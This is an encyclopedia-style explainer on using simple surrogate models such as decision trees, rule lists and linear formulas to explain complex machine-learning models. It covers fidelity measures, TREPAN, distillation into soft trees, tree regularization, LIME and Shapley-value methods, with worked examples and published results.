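# Explaining complex machine-learning models with simpler surrogate models

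## What a surrogate explanation is

A surrogate explanation uses a simple model to describe a more complicated machine-learning model. An analyst fits the simple model to imitate the complicated one, checks how well the two agree, and then reads the simple model as an account of what the complicated one does. The method needs only the complicated model's outputs, so it works even when the owner keeps the internals secret. Relying only on outputs also makes the method controversial, because two models can produce the same outputs in different ways.

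### Models people can read and models they cannot

A machine-learning model is a procedure that turns an input, such as a loan application or a chest scan, into an output, such as a decision or a probability. Its designers choose the general form of the procedure and leave many of its numbers for training to set. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures the errors and adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. A trained model is the procedure with its final numbers.

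The numbers in a neural network are mostly weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such a network as passing data through layers of connected nodes called neurons, with each weight giving the strength of one connection. A neuron multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns every negative sum into zero. The results go to the next layer. A network's depth is its number of layers, and deep networks have from three to several hundred or more. In a network for images, the first layers may respond to edges and later layers to combinations of edges, such as faces.

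A decision tree is much simpler. It is a branching series of yes-or-no tests, called splits, that ends in verdicts, called leaves. A tree with five splits has six leaves, so six rules cover every possible input. One rule might be to refuse the loan if the applicant earns under £30,000 and has missed a payment in the past year. A reader can trace any applicant to a leaf and see which change in the application would have led to a different leaf.

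By comparison, a small network with 100 inputs, two layers of 1,000 neurons each and a single output has 1,101,000 weights (100,000 + 1,000,000 + 1,000). Listing them would describe the network completely but explain almost nothing. After the first layer, no weight corresponds to a single input such as income or missed payments, because each one multiplies a mixture of all the inputs. A neuron also outputs zero when its sum is negative, so different weights matter for different applicants. The most capable current models are far larger, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* their inner workings "remain poorly understood".

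The target model is the complicated model that someone wants to explain. It may be a single network or a system of several models. The surrogate model, or surrogate, is a simpler model fitted to imitate the target. It is usually a kind of model that people can read, such as a short decision tree, a brief list of rules or a linear formula with few terms. A global surrogate is meant to describe the target model over all the inputs of interest, while a local surrogate is meant to describe it only near one input, such as an application that a bank rejected.

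### The common recipe

Nearly all surrogate methods follow the same five steps, which Politecnico di Torino (2024) lays out for global surrogates in its teaching slides.

1. Choose a set of inputs. For a global surrogate these can be the target model's own training data or new data of the same kind. For a local surrogate they are usually perturbations, meaning altered copies of the one input in question.
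2. Run the target model on every input and record its outputs.
3. Fit a simple model to those recorded outputs. Local methods often give more weight to the inputs closest to the one they have to explain.
4. Measure how closely the simple model's outputs agree with the target model's.
5. Read the simple model.

The surrogate is fitted only to the target model's outputs, not to the true answers, so whether an applicant actually repaid the loan does not affect the fit. If the target model makes a mistake, a good surrogate makes it too.

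The recipe leaves much open, especially in the first and third steps. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) traces the main differences among local methods to how they sample the neighbourhood of an input and weight the samples. A companion paper by the same researchers, *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, concludes that these methods extract different information from the target model and that their explanations are generally not comparable. Two local explanations of the same loan refusal can therefore conflict even if neither contains a mistake.

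Engineers also use the word "surrogate" for a fast statistical model that stands in for a slow simulator. Someone designing an aircraft wing may need thousands of airflow simulations, each of which takes hours or days. Designers usually run the simulator on a limited number of designs, fit a surrogate to the results and search that instead. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these emulators from the interpretable proxies used in explainable machine learning. An emulator must be fast and accurate, but it can be an opaque neural network, and Palar and colleagues wrote their survey partly to apply explanation methods to emulators. A surrogate built for explanation can be slow, but people must be able to understand it.

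### Fidelity

The agreement measured in the fourth step is called fidelity. When the outputs are categories, such as "approve" and "refuse", the simplest measure is a percentage:

fidelity = (inputs on which surrogate and target model give the same output) ÷ (inputs tested)

When the outputs are numbers, exact matches are rare and researchers commonly use R-squared, the share of the variation in the target model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. Write fᵢ for the target model's output on input i, gᵢ for the surrogate's output and f̄ for the average of the target model's outputs. Then

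R² = 1 − Σ(gᵢ − fᵢ)² ÷ Σ(fᵢ − f̄)²

Suppose the target model predicts default risks of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent for four borrowers, and the surrogate predicts 12, 18, 33 and 37. The squared differences add up to 4 + 4 + 9 + 9 = 26. The target model's outputs average 25, and their squared distances from that average add up to 500. R² is therefore 1 − 26/500, or about 0.95. A surrogate that always predicted the average would score zero, and a worse one below zero. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses R² to score local surrogates.

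The choice between percentage agreement and R-squared can change how well a surrogate appears to match its target model. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) points out that a target model that gives two cases probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 puts both in the "yes" class. Percentage agreement therefore treats the cases alike, while R-squared on the probabilities penalises a surrogate that misses the difference. Neither measure has an accepted pass mark, so whether 0.8 or 0.9 is good enough depends on what the explanation is for.

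Fidelity is a surrogate's agreement with the model it explains, whereas accuracy is agreement with the truth. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, from the 1990s, measured both for decision trees extracted from neural networks on four tasks. In the heart-disease task, the tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of test cases but classified only 81.8% correctly. The network classified 84.5% correctly, so most of the tree's errors probably came from the network. In a task of recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, the tree classified 87.6% of cases correctly but agreed with the network on only 85.7%. That tree could be good enough for making predictions, but it misrepresented the network's output in about one case in seven, including some cases that the tree classified correctly.

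A fidelity score is also specific to the inputs it was measured on, and it is an average over them. For example, a surrogate might be tested on 1,000 people, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority group.

| Group | People | Same output as target model | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 891 | 99% |
| Minority | 100 | 49 | 49% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 940 | 94% |

The surrogate matches the target model on 49 of the 100 minority cases, about what a coin toss would be expected to achieve with two possible outputs. For those people, the explanation carries no information about how the target model reached its decisions. The overall score is still a high 94% because the minority makes up a tenth of the test set, so even total failure there could lower it by no more than ten points.

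Surrogate errors also do damage when people use surrogates to check target models for discrimination. Suppose the target model approves loans for 80% of the majority and 25% of the minority, a gap of 55 points. Suppose too that the surrogate approves and the target model refuses in all 51 minority disagreements, while the nine in the majority almost cancel out. The surrogate then approves 76% of the minority. An auditor who looked only at the surrogate would find a gap of about 4 points and might pass the model as fair. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, the surrogate misstates the gap in approval rates by exactly the difference between its average errors on the two groups, counting the direction of each error.

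Balagopalan and colleagues also measured how large such differences get on real data. They fitted four kinds of surrogate to neural networks and to logistic regressions (simple linear classifiers), using records from finance, intensive care, law schools and criminal justice. The largest difference was for a network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam. LIME, a popular method for fitting local surrogates, matched that network 21.4 percentage points less often for the worst-served racial group than on average, although the overall fidelity of the local surrogates stayed above 85% throughout. For the intensive-care network, the shortfall was only 0.8 points. The 45-point shortfall in the invented example is larger than any they measured, but the same pattern occurs in real data, and its size is hard to guess in advance. The worst-served group was not always the minority,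 so an auditor cannot check only the smallest group.

The neglected cases can also be the points closest to the inputs being explained, rather than a social group. Burger fitted local surrogates around 50 inputs close to the decision boundary of a small neural network, and scored them by the mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities. The difference was 0.0536 over the full neighbourhoods but 0.1094, about twice as much, in the immediate surroundings of the inputs. The overall figure was lower because most of the test points lay further out, where the surrogates did better.

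All of these scores compare outputs. Whether a surrogate reaches its outputs by the same internal steps as the target model is a separate and contested question, and the degree to which it does is called mechanistic faithfulness. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) found in *Surrogate Fidelity* that language models that give the same answer often differ in which parts of the text led to it.

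### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

Making a surrogate bigger can raise its fidelity, but a surrogate that is too big no longer simplifies the target model. *LIMEtree* (2020) fits surrogate trees to image classifiers. With no limit on their depth, these trees matched the target model perfectly, because such a tree can grow a separate leaf for every data point if necessary. A tree that does this is a lookup table, which repeats the target model's outputs without summarising them.

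Some recent surrogates also give up a little readability for fidelity. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) compared surrogate formulas written by a large language model for 32 clinical models with an analyst's surrogates. The language model's formulas were more faithful for 28 of the 32 by R-squared, but they had a median of 128 terms, against 42 in the analyst's, and around 25 of the 128 were products of two variables. Few doctors would get much from reading 128 terms, even though both sets of formulas are linear and linear models have a reputation for being readable. Poyiadzi and colleagues argue more generally that a deep tree or a linear model with many terms can be difficult to interpret and may tell the reader little.

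Their own proposal adds a third quantity to complexity and fidelity: coverage, the size of the region the surrogate has to describe. A straight line can closely follow a short arc of a circle, though not the whole circle. Similarly, a simple surrogate that fails over the full range of inputs may do well on a small part of it. In one of their examples, a seven-leaf tree matched a target model on 92% of points across the entire input range. They argue that in a smaller, well-chosen region, a tree of that size could do at least as well, or a smaller tree could do equally well.

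Reducing coverage also has drawbacks. If a region is so small that the target model gives the same output everywhere inside it, a surrogate consisting of that one output would have perfect fidelity, but the applicant would learn nothing from it about what might have changed the decision. The choice of region can also change the explanation. Poyiadzi and colleagues trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, picked one point and fitted linear surrogates within circles of different sizes around it. In the widest circle, the surrogate gave the first feature a positive coefficient, so raising the feature appeared to raise the output. In the narrower circles, the coefficient was negative. Fidelity rose as the circles narrowed, then levelled off, and the scores gave little reason to prefer either of the two smallest circles. Poyiadzi and colleagues left that choice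 to the user and suggested showing people how the surrogate changes over a range of sizes.

A designer can fix two of the three quantities, but the target model then limits how good the third can be. For example, if a bank insists on at most five terms and on coverage of all its customers, it has to accept the resulting fidelity.

Researchers have responded to this dilemma in four ways. Some think one simple model can describe the whole target model well enough, while others think each prediction needs its own. A third group would use interpretable models from the start instead of surrogates, and a fourth replaces some parts of the network with surrogates. They disagree on five questions: whether matching a model's outputs shows how it works, whether a simple model can still approximate networks as they grow deeper, whether surrogates can explain several models working together, whether the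 match holds on unfamiliar inputs, and whether the explanations help the people who rely on them.

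## The view that one simple model can describe the whole

A global surrogate needs only its target model's outputs, so the same procedure works whatever the target's architecture or training method, including on a neural network, a committee of networks or a vendor's model behind a web page. Craven (1996) argues in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* that a decision tree also has the advantage of completeness, because it classifies every possible input, whereas someone who collects rules one at a time finds it increasingly hard to tell which inputs the rules still miss. A bank's auditor can read a whole twelve-leaf tree and notice a leaf that rejects applicants for having repaid a loan early. Explanations of single decisions would reveal that rule only if someone happened to ask about an affected applicant.

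### Reading rules off the weights

In the early 1990s, most methods for extracting rules from a neural network started from its weights. Craven illustrates the task with one output neuron and five yes-or-no inputs, whose weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. The neuron outputs 1 if the weighted sum is above 9. Three rules describe it exactly: the output is 1 when inputs 1, 2 and 3 are on; when 1 and 2 are on and 5 is off; and when 1 and 3 are on and 5 is off.

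Finding such rules in a larger network is hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A rule can require an input to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ rules, and twenty inputs allow about 3.5 billion. In 1988, Saito and Nakano tested candidate rules by running the network, and they limited the number of conditions in a rule to keep the search manageable. As a result, their method could accept rules that were too general.

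Other researchers wrote rules for each hidden neuron (one between the inputs and the outputs) and then chained the rules together. This shortens the search, but it treats every neuron as either on or off, and trained neurons often take values in between. The rule sets also grow with the network, even when a bigger network computes nothing more complicated. Several of these methods required a special training procedure, so they couldn't be used on a network already trained in the normal way. Craven concluded that the field's methods lacked generality, scaled badly, or both.

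### How TREPAN works

Craven and Shavlik designed their algorithm, TREPAN, to avoid these limits by not using the network's weights. TREPAN grows a decision tree and uses the network as an oracle, which labels any input it is given. Ordinary tree-growing programs have to choose their lowest splits from the few training examples that reach that part of the tree, but TREPAN can generate as many extra examples as it needs and have the network label them.

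1. Run the network on its own training examples and replace the true answers with the network's outputs. Begin with a tree that consists of a single leaf.
2. Count the training examples that reach the leaf due for splitting. If there are fewer than a set minimum (1,000 in the original paper, 10,000 in Craven's thesis), generate more. TREPAN draws each feature's value at random from its distribution in the training data, makes sure that the new input passes every test on the path to the leaf, and runs the network on it.
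3. Find the yes-or-no test that best separates the network's output classes, and try to improve it by adding conditions. This produces an "m-of-n" test, which an input passes if it meets at least m of n listed conditions.
4. Check each new branch. If TREPAN is 95% confident that at least 95% of the inputs arriving there get the same output from the network, the branch ends in a leaf.
5. Choose the next leaf to split by multiplying the share of inputs that reach it by the share of those on which tree and network disagree. Take the leaf with the highest product, and stop at the size limit.

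The fifth step makes the growth "best-first". A leaf that receives 40% of inputs and gets 10% of them wrong scores 0.04. A leaf that receives 5% and gets half of them wrong scores 0.025, so it is expanded later. The m-of-n tests save space. Craven's five-input neuron needs three ordinary rules, but a tree can express it as "input 1 is on" followed by "at least two of these hold: 2 is on, 3 is on, 5 is off".

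Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on networks with one hidden layer of at most 40 neurons, and limited the trees to 15 internal nodes, the points where a tree applies a test. For comparison, they ran C4.5, a popular program that learns trees directly from data.

| Task | Fidelity of TREPAN tree | Internal nodes, TREPAN | Internal nodes, C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
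| Promoters in DNA | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Party of US representatives, from votes | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

Counting nodes favours TREPAN somewhat, because a single m-of-n test can contain many conditions. If each condition is counted separately, TREPAN's promoter tree has 23.8 to C4.5's 11.2, but its protein-coding tree still has only 36 to C4.5's 155. TREPAN's trees were also more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, significantly so on all but the promoter task. The networks had evidently found patterns that C4.5 missed in the same data, and small trees extracted from the networks could express a good part of those patterns.

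In his thesis, Craven allowed trees of up to 31 internal nodes and reported fidelities between 89.1% and 96.8% on six tasks, one of which had ensembles of 20 networks as its targets. His results were much worse for a network other researchers had trained to forecast the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. A single split brought agreement on "up" or "down" to nearly 80%, and thirty more splits barely raised it. Craven explains that the network's forecasts clustered around zero, so its answer flipped between up and down in many small regions that the tree could not reproduce. The tree did better on large forecast movements, and trading on its predictions over the 216 test days would have earned almost the same profit as trading on the network's. Even so, the tree would not satisfy someone who wanted to know why the network predicted "up" on a particular day, since it gave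 the opposite answer about one day in five. Craven based TREPAN's design on the conjecture that in many tasks no concise description matches the network completely.

### Distillation and soft decision trees

TREPAN learns only from the class that the network chooses, but most classifiers output a probability for every class. Given a handwritten 3, a network might assign 90% to "3", 9% to "8" and almost nothing to "1". The smaller probabilities show that the image looks more like an 8 than a 1. Distillation uses this information by training one model, the student, to reproduce all the probabilities that another model, the teacher, outputs. Engineers mostly distil large models into smaller ones that run faster.

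Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used distillation to get a model that people could follow. An ordinary split tests one feature and sends the input left or right. A split in a soft tree multiplies every feature of the input x by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability with the S-shaped logistic function σ:

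probability of going right = σ(w·x + b)

Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities, and the probability of reaching it is the product of the probabilities along its path. A slight change to any weight changes the output only slightly. Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks by many small corrections, can therefore adjust the whole tree at once, whereas ordinary tree-building programs choose one split at a time. Frosst and Hinton classify an image using only the most probable leaf, and they use the path to that leaf as the explanation.

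On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the network classified 99.21% of test images correctly. A soft tree with eight levels of splits reached 94.45% when trained directly on the true labels. A tree of the same depth reached 96.76% when trained on a mixture of the true labels and the network's outputs, which closed about half the gap between the tree and the network. Distillation also raised the tree's accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60% at predicting the outcome of Connect Four games, and from 78.0% to 81.0% at recognising printed letters. The teacher for the letters task was an ensemble of networks with 95.9% accuracy.

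Frosst and Hinton report accuracy but not fidelity, though the accuracies can be used to bound it. The share of cases on which two models disagree is at least the difference between their error rates and at most the sum. This puts the tree's fidelity between 96.0% and 97.6% for the digits and between 76.9% and 85.1% for the letters, so the tree disagreed with its teacher on at least one letter in seven.

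The soft tree is also harder to read than a TREPAN tree. Its eight levels contain 255 splits, and although a reader needs only eight of them for any one image, each is a pattern of weights over all the pixels. Some patterns are recognizable. In a smaller tree, for example, one split detects ink in the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. Frosst and Hinton say that the tree "works in a completely different way" from the network, and they propose using it instead of the network wherever explanations are essential. The tree then makes the decisions itself, so its disagreements with the network reduce accuracy somewhat but don't mislead anyone. When a surrogate only explains the network's decisions, such disagreements can mislead people about how those decisions were made.

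### Training the network to suit the tree

Many different networks can fit the same data about equally well. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, reasoned that some of them must be easier to imitate than others, and looked for those during training. Their method, tree regularization, adds a penalty to the error that training normally minimises:

total cost = prediction error + λ × average path length

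The method finds the path length by fitting a decision tree to the network's current outputs and averaging the number of tests an input goes through before it reaches a leaf. The designer sets λ, and a higher value gives a simpler tree but some loss of accuracy. Gradient descent also requires a measure of how the penalty responds to a small change in each weight, which a tree-growing program cannot supply. Wu and colleagues solved this by training a second, small network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights.

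They applied the method to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, to predict the course of sepsis and HIV and to recognise speech sounds. For each of 12 prediction targets, one of them artificial, a single tree matched its network on 81% to 93% of test cases. A sepsis specialist found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible because its four variables all measure breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital surprised him because it gave high risks to some young patients without organ failure and low risks to some with it, which led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. Auditors hope to make this kind of discovery with a global surrogate, but death in hospital was also the target with the lowest fidelity, 81%, so the tree's odd predictions may not have reflected the network's behaviour.

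A later version has an average fidelity of 89%, but it uses several trees instead of one. In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) divide the inputs into regions that mean something to the user, such as surgical and medical patients, and fit one tree to each. They penalize only the regions with the longest paths, because penalizing the sum over all regions made the easy regions trivial and left the hard ones complicated. The group, which included several inventors of the original method, now argued that a global explanation simple enough to understand is "unlikely to be faithful to the model across all inputs".

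The fidelity scores alone do not prove them right, because the 12 scores from 2017 also average about 89%, though on different tasks and networks. The benefit of regions is in accuracy. On an artificial problem with five regions, the network that had to suit a single tree classified 84.5% of test points correctly, while the one that had to suit five trees classified 93.1% correctly with only slightly longer paths.

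Wu and colleagues want the network to depart from its tree on difficult examples, so they do not aim for perfect fidelity. That is reasonable for prediction, but the explanation then tends to fail on the cases where a doctor would most like to have one. Only the people who train the network can use tree regularization, so it also loses the advantage that made global surrogates attractive to outsiders.

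### A student as large as its teacher

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled networks into students with exactly the same architecture. Such a student could match its teacher perfectly by having the same weights. Limited capacity therefore cannot explain a mismatch between them, although it is the natural explanation when a small tree matches a network on only 85% of cases.

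On an easy problem, classifying handwritten digits with a small network and plenty of training images, teacher and student agreed on over 99% of test images. But for a 56-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80%, even with the largest supply of extra synthetic images that Stanton and colleagues tried. They found similarly low fidelity with another architecture, a larger image collection and film reviews.

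More varied training images helped only a little. Stanton and colleagues then found that the student often failed to match the teacher even on the images it had trained on. In a simplified test with 20-layer networks, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Agreement rose to nearly 100% when the student's starting weights were a blend of random numbers and the teacher's final weights, with the teacher's share at 37.5%. With a share of 25% or less, training settled on a different and worse solution. The student therefore had the capacity to match its teacher, but gradient descent did not find the right weights.

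A low fidelity score therefore does not prove that the surrogate is too simple, since some of the shortfall may come from a search that missed the best surrogate of that size. This applies most directly to soft trees, which also rely on gradient descent. TREPAN and C4.5 can miss the best tree too, because they fix each split before considering the ones below it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) suggests giving the target model's outputs, in place of the true labels, to the solvers that already find optimal small trees for ordinary data. (If the target is itself an ensemble of decision trees, it can be converted exactly into one tree.) However, a tree with ten ordinary splits divides the inputs into only eleven regions, so even the best search cannot make it follow a boundary that needs thousands. How large a tree must be to imitate a deep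 network is a separate question.

Stanton and colleagues also ran a control that affects how fidelity scores should be interpreted. They measured how often students distilled from an unrelated teacher agreed with the original teacher. The agreement was often nearly as high as for students distilled from the original teacher, because accurate models agree wherever both are right.

Craven and Shavlik ran no such control, but their accuracy figures allow a rough one. On a two-class task, a network and a tree agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the expected agreement on the heart-disease task would be 72%. The TREPAN tree reached 94.1%, so it had clearly copied the network, including its mistakes. On the promoter task, the expected agreement would be 81%, and the tree reached 85.7%. Real models tend to fail on the same hard cases, which would make the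 expected agreement higher, so the promoter tree may have copied very little that was peculiar to its network.

### Recent global surrogates

Much of the recent work on global surrogates changes what a surrogate tree's leaves contain. An ordinary tree gives one constant answer per leaf, so it can only approximate a slope in steps, which takes many splits. A model-based tree has a small formula, usually linear, in each leaf. Suppose a target model's estimate of default risk falls steadily with income, and falls faster for people who have missed payments. A model-based tree can capture this with one split on missed payments and a straight line on either side.

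*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares four algorithms for growing such trees. One of them, SLIM, tries every possible split, fits a formula to the data on each side and keeps the split with the smallest total error. This is slow, and it favours features that offer many places to split. The other three (MOB, CTree and GUIDE) reduce that bias by using a statistical test to choose the feature before they look for the split point. Herbinger and colleagues scored the trees by R-squared, number of leaves and stability, meaning whether slightly different training data led to the same division of the inputs. Stability matters a good deal if people are to read the tree as a fact about the target model.

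A random forest is an ensemble of many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, the broadest comparison so far, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) tested 12 ways of explaining a forest on 67 benchmark data sets and in 11 simulations. No method was best on every criterion. SLIM was the strongest for forests that predict numbers. For forests that predict categories, the best overall was inTrees, which assembles a short rule list from the forest's branches. Fidelity was an imperfect guide for choosing a surrogate, because in the simulations the surrogates that best matched a forest's outputs did not always rely on the same variables as the forest. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that matching a forest's predictions is not enough to explain it.

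*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* reports the highest fidelity figures of 2026 for models trained on real data. In this study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote very long formulas to approximate models that predicted death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about the patient. GPT-6 Astra could only submit invented patients and read the predictions, and it typically finished in 16 minutes.

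| Target model | R², GPT-6 Astra | R², analyst's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 |

(An explainable boosting machine adds up one curve per input and a few for pairs of inputs, while gradient boosting builds many trees in sequence, each correcting the ones before it.)

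For two of the networks, the researchers also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights. R-squared rose only from 0.947 to 0.951, which supports Craven and Shavlik's original assumption that an analyst can match a model's outputs almost as well without looking inside it. However, the networks were small, with at most two hidden layers of 8 to 32 neurons, and they predicted no better than the logistic regressions, so the functions they had learned were probably close to a simple formula. Even so, they were the hardest of the four kinds of model to describe.

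Surrogate models can score perfectly on artificial problems. In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), two methods each reproduced every test output of a network that classifies the nodes of an artificial graph. One method used six rules and the other used four.

Fewer studies have used larger and messier data. Fabbretti, Pasquino and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models*, say that researchers have tested existing rule-extraction methods only on synthetic problems or on data with few features. They extracted rules from models trained on ten years of accounts from 50,718 Italian firms, using a search that repeatedly varies and selects candidate rules. The rules linked default to high debt and weak internal cash generation, as an economist would expect. The paper also describes two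 recent methods, ECLAIRE and DEXiRE, that return to building rules from a network's hidden layers. ECLAIRE achieves high fidelity this way but sometimes produces longer rule sets.

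## The view that each prediction needs its own simple model

A global surrogate that agrees with a bank's model on 90% of loan applications gets the model's decision wrong for one applicant in ten, so it cannot explain those decisions. A local surrogate only has to match the model for one applicant and others much like them. Researchers who favour local surrogates accept that no short description fits a complicated model on every input. They argue that people affected by a decision usually ask about that decision, and that a doctor looking at a patient's risk score wants to know about that patient.

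A mathematical argument also supports this view. No straight line fits f(x) = x² over a wide range, but the line 9 + 6(x − 3) touches the curve at x = 3, and its error is (x − 3)², which is 1 at x = 4 and only 0.01 at x = 3.1. Near a given input, a smooth function of many features can likewise be approximated by a flat surface with one slope per feature. A network with a very complicated surface can therefore have a simple description near one input. The argument is weaker for a random forest, whose output is constant over small regions and jumps at their borders. Close enough to almost any input, every slope is zero, so a local surrogate has to cover a wider neighbourhood to show how the features affect the output.

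In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the best-known method of this kind. They argued that an explanation must at least match the model's behaviour near the input it explains, and that a feature can matter to the model overall without mattering to a particular prediction. For example, the size of the deposit may decide most mortgage applications but make no difference to an applicant whose income is below a fixed minimum.

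### How LIME works

LIME begins by rewriting the input as a list of features that people can understand, whatever features the target model uses. For a text, each different word is a feature, where 1 keeps the word and 0 removes it. For an image, a standard algorithm makes the features by dividing the image into super-pixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. A 1 leaves a patch unchanged and a 0 turns it grey. A film review with 60 different words becomes a list of 60 ones, and a perturbation is the same list with some of the ones changed to zeros.

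1. Decide at random how many features to keep, then pick them at random. Repeat this several thousand times.
2. Turn each list back into a text or image, run the target model on it and record the probability of the class in question.
3. Weight each perturbation by its nearness to the original input.
4. Select the K most useful features, where K is a limit set by the user, and fit a linear formula in those features to the recorded probabilities.
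5. Show the user the K coefficients.

In symbols, f is the target model, g is a candidate surrogate and x is the input. Each perturbation has two forms: z is the altered text or image, and z′ is its list of ones and zeros. LIME looks for the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² and π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² ÷ σ²)

L adds up the squared differences between surrogate and target, each weighted by π. D is the distance between the perturbation and the original input, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A perturbation at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at 2σ has a weight of 0.02. Ω is the penalty on complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for formulas with up to K features and to infinity for longer ones. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with the lasso, a kind of regression that pushes weak coefficients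 to zero, and then fits their coefficients by weighted least squares.

One example was a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy on test posts. For one post, LIME gave high weights to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection, and this could not be seen from its accuracy score. In another example, an image network classified an acoustic guitar as electric, and LIME highlighted the fretboard, which makes the mistake easy to understand.

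Ribeiro and colleagues also checked LIME against models with known workings. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews, with each model using at most ten words per review. LIME's explanations recovered over 90% of the words the models used. This is better evidence than agreement between outputs, although the models were simple enough to read without LIME.

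They acknowledged two limits. The simplified features may be unable to express what the model does. For example, if a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no patch of the image is responsible. The target model may also be so strongly curved, even near the input, that no linear formula fits it, so they suggested showing users how well the formula fits the perturbations. For people who want to judge the whole model, they added a procedure that selects a few explanations covering as many of the important features as possible. In trials, it helped people choose the better of two classifiers.

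### Shapley values

LIME leaves the choice of weights to its designers and users. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived the weights from a rule for sharing credit that Lloyd Shapley proposed in game theory in 1953. Shapley's rule divides a gain among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and the gain is the difference between the model's prediction and a baseline.

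A model with two yes-or-no features is enough to show how the rule works. Let a = 1 mean that a borrower has missed a payment and b = 1 that the borrower has a low income, and let the model's estimate of default risk be

f = 0.2 + 0.5a + 0.1b + 0.2ab

A borrower with neither a missed payment nor a low income has a risk of 0.2. A missed payment alone raises the risk to 0.7, a low income alone to 0.3, and both together to 1.0. The two problems interact, meaning each adds more risk when the other is present.

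Consider a borrower with both problems. Starting from 0.2, the missed payment adds 0.5 and the low income then adds 0.3. In the opposite order, the low income adds 0.1 and the missed payment then adds 0.7. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders, so the missed payment gets (0.5 + 0.7) ÷ 2 = 0.6 and the low income gets (0.3 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.2. For M features, the general formula is

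φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and the factorials count the orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee showed that among explanations that add up one number per feature, including LIME's, only Shapley values have three properties together. Local accuracy means that the numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features, its number does not fall. With its usual weights, LIME violates local accuracy, consistency, or both.

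The formula needs the model's output when some features are missing, but few models can run on incomplete input. Lundberg and Lee define that output as the model's average prediction given the known features. To estimate it, they often assume that the features are independent and fill the gaps with values from other examples, which can produce unrealistic combinations. Another difficulty is that the number of sets doubles with each extra feature, reaching 1,048,576 with 20 features.

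### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for estimating Shapley values, is the same kind of weighted linear fit as LIME. It has no complexity penalty, and it replaces LIME's weights with

π(z′) = (M − 1) ÷ [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

Here s is the number of features switched on in the perturbation, and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. Lundberg and Lee proved that if the fit includes every possible perturbation, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. When s is 0 or M, the formula's denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so in practice the surrogate must match the target model exactly on the empty input and on the full one.

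With four features, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 0.25 to each perturbation that keeps one or three features and 0.125 to each that keeps two. An almost empty input therefore counts as much as an almost complete one, whereas LIME's weights shrink steadily with distance from the original. Kernel SHAP is local in that it explains one prediction, but it does not describe how small changes to the input affect that prediction. The case for it therefore depends on the three properties, not on the argument that surfaces are nearly flat close up.

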